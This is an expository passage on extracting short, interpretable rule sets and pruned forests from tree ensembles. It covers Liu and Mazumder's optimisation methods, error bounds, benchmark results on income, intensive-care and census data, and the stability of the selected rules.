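Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, choose the rules and their lengths together. Their method can end a rule at any node, meaning any group that a tree forms, so choosing a node near the top gives a short rule. With outcomes measured from their average, it solves

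$$\min_{z,w}\ \frac12\sum_{k=1}^n\Big(y_k-\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i R_i(x_k)\Big)^2+\frac1{2\gamma}\sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average outcome at node $i$, $w_i$ its weight, and $z_i$ is 1 if the method keeps the node and 0 if not. The last term discourages large weights. There are three constraints:

- Only kept nodes can have a nonzero weight.
- If the method keeps a node, it can't keep any node below it in the same tree.
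- The kept nodes must fit a budget, $\sum_i a_i z_i \le K$. With $a_i=1$ the budget limits the number of rules. With $a_i$ equal to the node's depth, it limits the total number of conditions. It can also count the different variables in each rule.

The rent tree shows the effect of the budget if we ignore the penalty on weights. With two rules, the best choice is "small" and "large", which gives a squared error of 8. With three, the method keeps all three leaves, and the error falls to 2. Those leaves have depths of one, two and two, so keeping them requires a depth budget of five. A depth budget of three or four still gives "small" and "large", because "small" and "large and near" would give an error of 10.

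Finding the best set of nodes is a hard search problem. The exact algorithm of Liu and colleagues picks 20 rules from 100 trees of depth three in under two seconds for 1,000 cases, but needs almost an hour for 500 trees of depth four and 10,000 cases. A faster algorithm improves the selection in one tree at a time while holding the others fixed. It can process 500 trees of depth seven in minutes, but may stop at a selection that isn't the best.

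### What the error bound guarantees

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the exact solution. Let $f^*$ be the true relation, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $D$ the maximum depth. For a budget of $K$ rules and no penalty on weights, the bound says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor,

$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2 \lesssim \min_{f}\|f-f^*\|_n^2+\sigma^2\,\frac{KD\log(enp)}{n}+\sigma^2\,\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

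The minimum is over all weighted combinations of at most $K$ rules from the same ensemble. With enough data, the method therefore does about as well as the best such combination chosen with knowledge of the true relation. If no such combination describes the relation well, the bound allows a large error.

The number of recorded variables matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm, as in the bounds for greedy trees. Limiting the total depth of the rules instead of their number removes the factor $D$, but ten rules of depth six then need a budget of 60 instead of 10, so this helps only if short rules are good enough.

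The theorem is about the error at the inputs of the training cases, so it doesn't directly cover new cases. It also doesn't cover the faster algorithm, which Liu and colleagues used for their main accuracy tests. The case for the method therefore depends mostly on those tests.

### Ten rules for household income

One of their examples predicts household income from the 2022 General Social Survey, an American survey with about 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables in this data set. Another predicts how long patients stay in intensive care, using 217 variables for 21,023 admissions. The table shows the $R^2$ on new cases:

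| Model | Household income | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.28 (four rules) | 0.21 |
| Boosted trees | 0.55 (500 trees of depth 6) | 0.32 (1,000 trees of depth 3) |
| Ten extracted rules | 0.50 | 0.31 |

For household income, ten rules replace 32,000 and keep about four fifths of the ensemble's advantage over the single tree. Part of that advantage comes from having ten rules instead of four. The rest probably comes from letting rules overlap, since a tree puts each respondent in exactly one group.

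Across 25 data sets, the median $R^2$ was about 10% lower with ten rules than with the full ensemble, and about 5% lower with 25 rules. A 10% drop in $R^2$ raises the squared error by only 4% if the ensemble's $R^2$ is 0.30, but almost triples it if the ensemble's $R^2$ is 0.95.

Shortening the rules improved predictions substantially. The strongest competitor was FIRE, an earlier method that selects rules but keeps their full length. The new method's $R^2$ was about 8% higher than FIRE's with trees of depth three and about 50% higher with trees of depth seven.

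Liu and colleagues present the intensive-care rules as a scorecard. A reader starts from the average stay and adds the days for every rule that applies. Four of the ten rules are:

| Conditions | Days |
|---|---|
| On a ventilator in the first 24 hours, at least 9 diagnosis codes, at least 10 measurements of breath volume | +2.93 |
| On a ventilator, at least 17 diagnosis codes, no pressure-support ventilation | +3.05 |
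| At least 22 diagnosis codes | +1.86 |
| At most 7 diagnosis codes | −0.85 |

Each line is easy to follow, but the effect of diagnosis codes is spread over four lines. Going from 7 codes to 22 adds 8.69 days for a patient who meets the other conditions, but only 2.71 days for one who isn't on a ventilator. Two step curves, one for each kind of patient, would show this more clearly.

The scorecard also lets a reader question the inputs. Liu and colleagues describe the diagnosis codes as recorded at admission, but hospitals often finalise such codes for billing after a patient leaves, and a long stay may produce more codes. Anyone who wanted to use the model would have to check when the codes were recorded. This problem would be much harder to notice among 1,000 trees.

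*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) requires exactly one selected rule to apply to each training case, so the reader has to check only one rule per prediction. New cases could still match several rules or none, so the model also needs a way to handle them.

### Ten trees for the census

*ForestPrune* (Liu and Mazumder, 2023) shortens trees by cutting off their lower layers. For a large flat near the centre, the rent tree's prediction is 9, plus 3 from the first split, plus 2 from the second. Removing the bottom layer removes the 2. The algorithm goes through the trees repeatedly, tries every depth for each one, including zero, and keeps the depth that best balances error and size. It can then reweight the remaining trees and select a few of them.

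Their example predicts what share of households in a small area, called a tract, will return the census form. The data cover about 50,000 tracts and 295 variables:

| Model | Variables used | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forest of 500 trees, depth 6 | 295 | 7.54 |
| Ten pruned trees | 14 | 8.47 |
| Single tree | not given | 10.6 |

The ten trees are shallow. Some split only once, for example on the share of renters or of college students, and others combine two variables, such as education and poverty. Curves and heatmaps can show such trees in full, and 14 variables are few enough to discuss one by one.

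Liu and Mazumder call the loss of accuracy nominal, which understates a 12% rise in the typical error and a 26% rise in the squared error. This loss may be acceptable for understanding why some areas respond less, but it could lead to poor decisions about where to send staff.

Pruning for size alone doesn't make a forest readable. In tests on 25 data sets, ForestPrune made large forests 10 to 20 times smaller with only 1% to 5% more error. But in one of the paper's illustrations, the pruned forest still had 95 trees and 7,247 nodes. In the census example, most of the gain in readability came from selecting ten trees.

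### Whether the large ensemble was needed

These examples show that a small model can predict nearly as well as a large one, but not that an analyst has to fit the large one first.

For the census data, there is good evidence that fitting a forest first isn't necessary. *Predicting Census Survey Response Rates With Parsimonious Additive Models and Structured Interactions* (Ibrahim, Mazumder and colleagues, 2021) fitted curves and pair effects directly to the same database, with a penalty on the number of effects. The resulting models predicted about as well as boosted trees and neural networks, and used about half as many variables. For example, a one-point increase in the share of renters goes with a 0.33-point drop in the response rate where many people speak little English, but a 0.21-point drop where few do.

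Other evidence favours starting with an ensemble. Liu and colleagues compared their extracted rules with small models fitted directly, including sums of a few greedy trees and compact versions of BART. The rules had a higher average $R^2$ at every size from 5 to 30 rules. A large ensemble provides tens of thousands of candidate rules, while a greedy method building a small model fixes each split as it goes. But the comparison doesn't include EBMs or the optimised trees that Rudin recommends, so it doesn't show that extraction beats the best direct methods.

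The ensemble may therefore be useful for finding rules even when it isn't needed for making predictions. It is less clear how large it has to be. A hundred shallow trees might contain ten rules as good as those from 500 deep ones.

The Census Bureau decided against large ensembles because of their variables as well as their size. In 2012 it held a public competition to predict census response, and ensembles won. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the best one used nearly 340 variables. Some of the winners' variables weren't publicly available, and others, such as the response rates of neighbouring areas, predicted well but weren't something the Bureau could act on. The Bureau chose a less accurate linear model with 25 variables. Pruning could have shortened the winning models, but the remaining rules might still have used unsuitable variables.

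### Whether the same rules come back

A short list of rules looks like a finding about the world, so it matters whether slightly different data would produce the same list. When many models are nearly equal in accuracy, it often won't. In *MOSS* (2025), Liu and Mazumder measure the overlap between two lists $R_1$ and $R_2$ as

$$\frac{2\,|R_1\cap R_2|}{|R_1|+|R_2|},$$

which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they share no rule.

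Their method first counts how often each rule occurs across the trees of a random forest. Another method, SIRUS, simply keeps the most frequent rules, which makes the list stable but ignores how well the rules predict together. MOSS instead looks for the most accurate set of rules whose total frequency is above a chosen minimum. In the table, the accuracy-only method is RuleFit for the galaxy data and FIRE for the others. The numbers are $R^2$ on new cases, with the number of rules that came back in every repetition in brackets where the paper gives it:

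| Data | Full forest | Accuracy only | Frequency only (SIRUS) | MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy velocities | | 0.85 (0) | 0.74 (2) | 0.83 (4) |
| Seabirds' place in the food chain | 0.58 | 0.59 (0) | 0.30 | 0.57 (5) |
| Survey response in California | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.73 (4) |

The seabird result is the most worrying because FIRE's rules predicted as well as the whole forest, yet none of them appeared in every repetition. A biologist who read only one list could not have seen that the rules were unstable. MOSS was much more stable and only slightly less accurate. The same was true on 30 further data sets, where its $R^2$ was on average 2% below FIRE's and its overlap score was almost three times as high.

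The overlap score counts a rule with a cut at 61 m² as different from one with a cut at 60 m², so some of the instability is harmless, although Liu and Mazumder report similar results with other measures. Even with MOSS, most rules on a list may change. A stable rule can still use a proxy if the proxy predicts equally well in every sample.

The household-income rules come from a method that selects for accuracy and size, not stability. With almost four variables per respondent, another sample could easily produce a different set of ten rules with an $R^2$ near 0.50. An analyst can check this by repeating the whole procedure, including fitting the ensemble, on resampled data.

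### Replacing a forest or imitating it

A small model can either replace the forest or imitate it while the forest continues to make the predictions. The ten income rules are meant as a replacement, and Liu and colleagues fit their weights to the actual outcomes. To build an imitation, an analyst fits a small model, often a single tree, to the forest's *predictions*.

A set of rules that replaces the forest should be judged by its accuracy on new cases. The rules make the predictions themselves, so a reader who follows them knows exactly how each prediction was reached. A computer can also check guarantees for them easily, as it can for any ensemble of a few small trees. A rule with three conditions is like a tree with four leaves, so ten such rules have at most $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations of leaves.

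Rules that imitate a forest should be judged by how closely their predictions agree with the forest's, and similar accuracy doesn't ensure close agreement. Suppose someone uses the ten income rules to explain the 500 trees, and the rules' additional error is unrelated to the forest's own error. The gap between an $R^2$ of 0.55 and one of 0.50 then means that the two predictions typically differ by 22% of the standard deviation of income, or about 11,000 dollars per household if the standard deviation is 50,000 dollars.

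For a lender, such differences can turn an approval into a refusal. If the forest refuses an applicant whom the ten rules would have approved, the rules can't explain the refusal. If the lender uses the ten rules to make the decision, they are the actual reasons for it, but the lender loses any extra accuracy the forest had.
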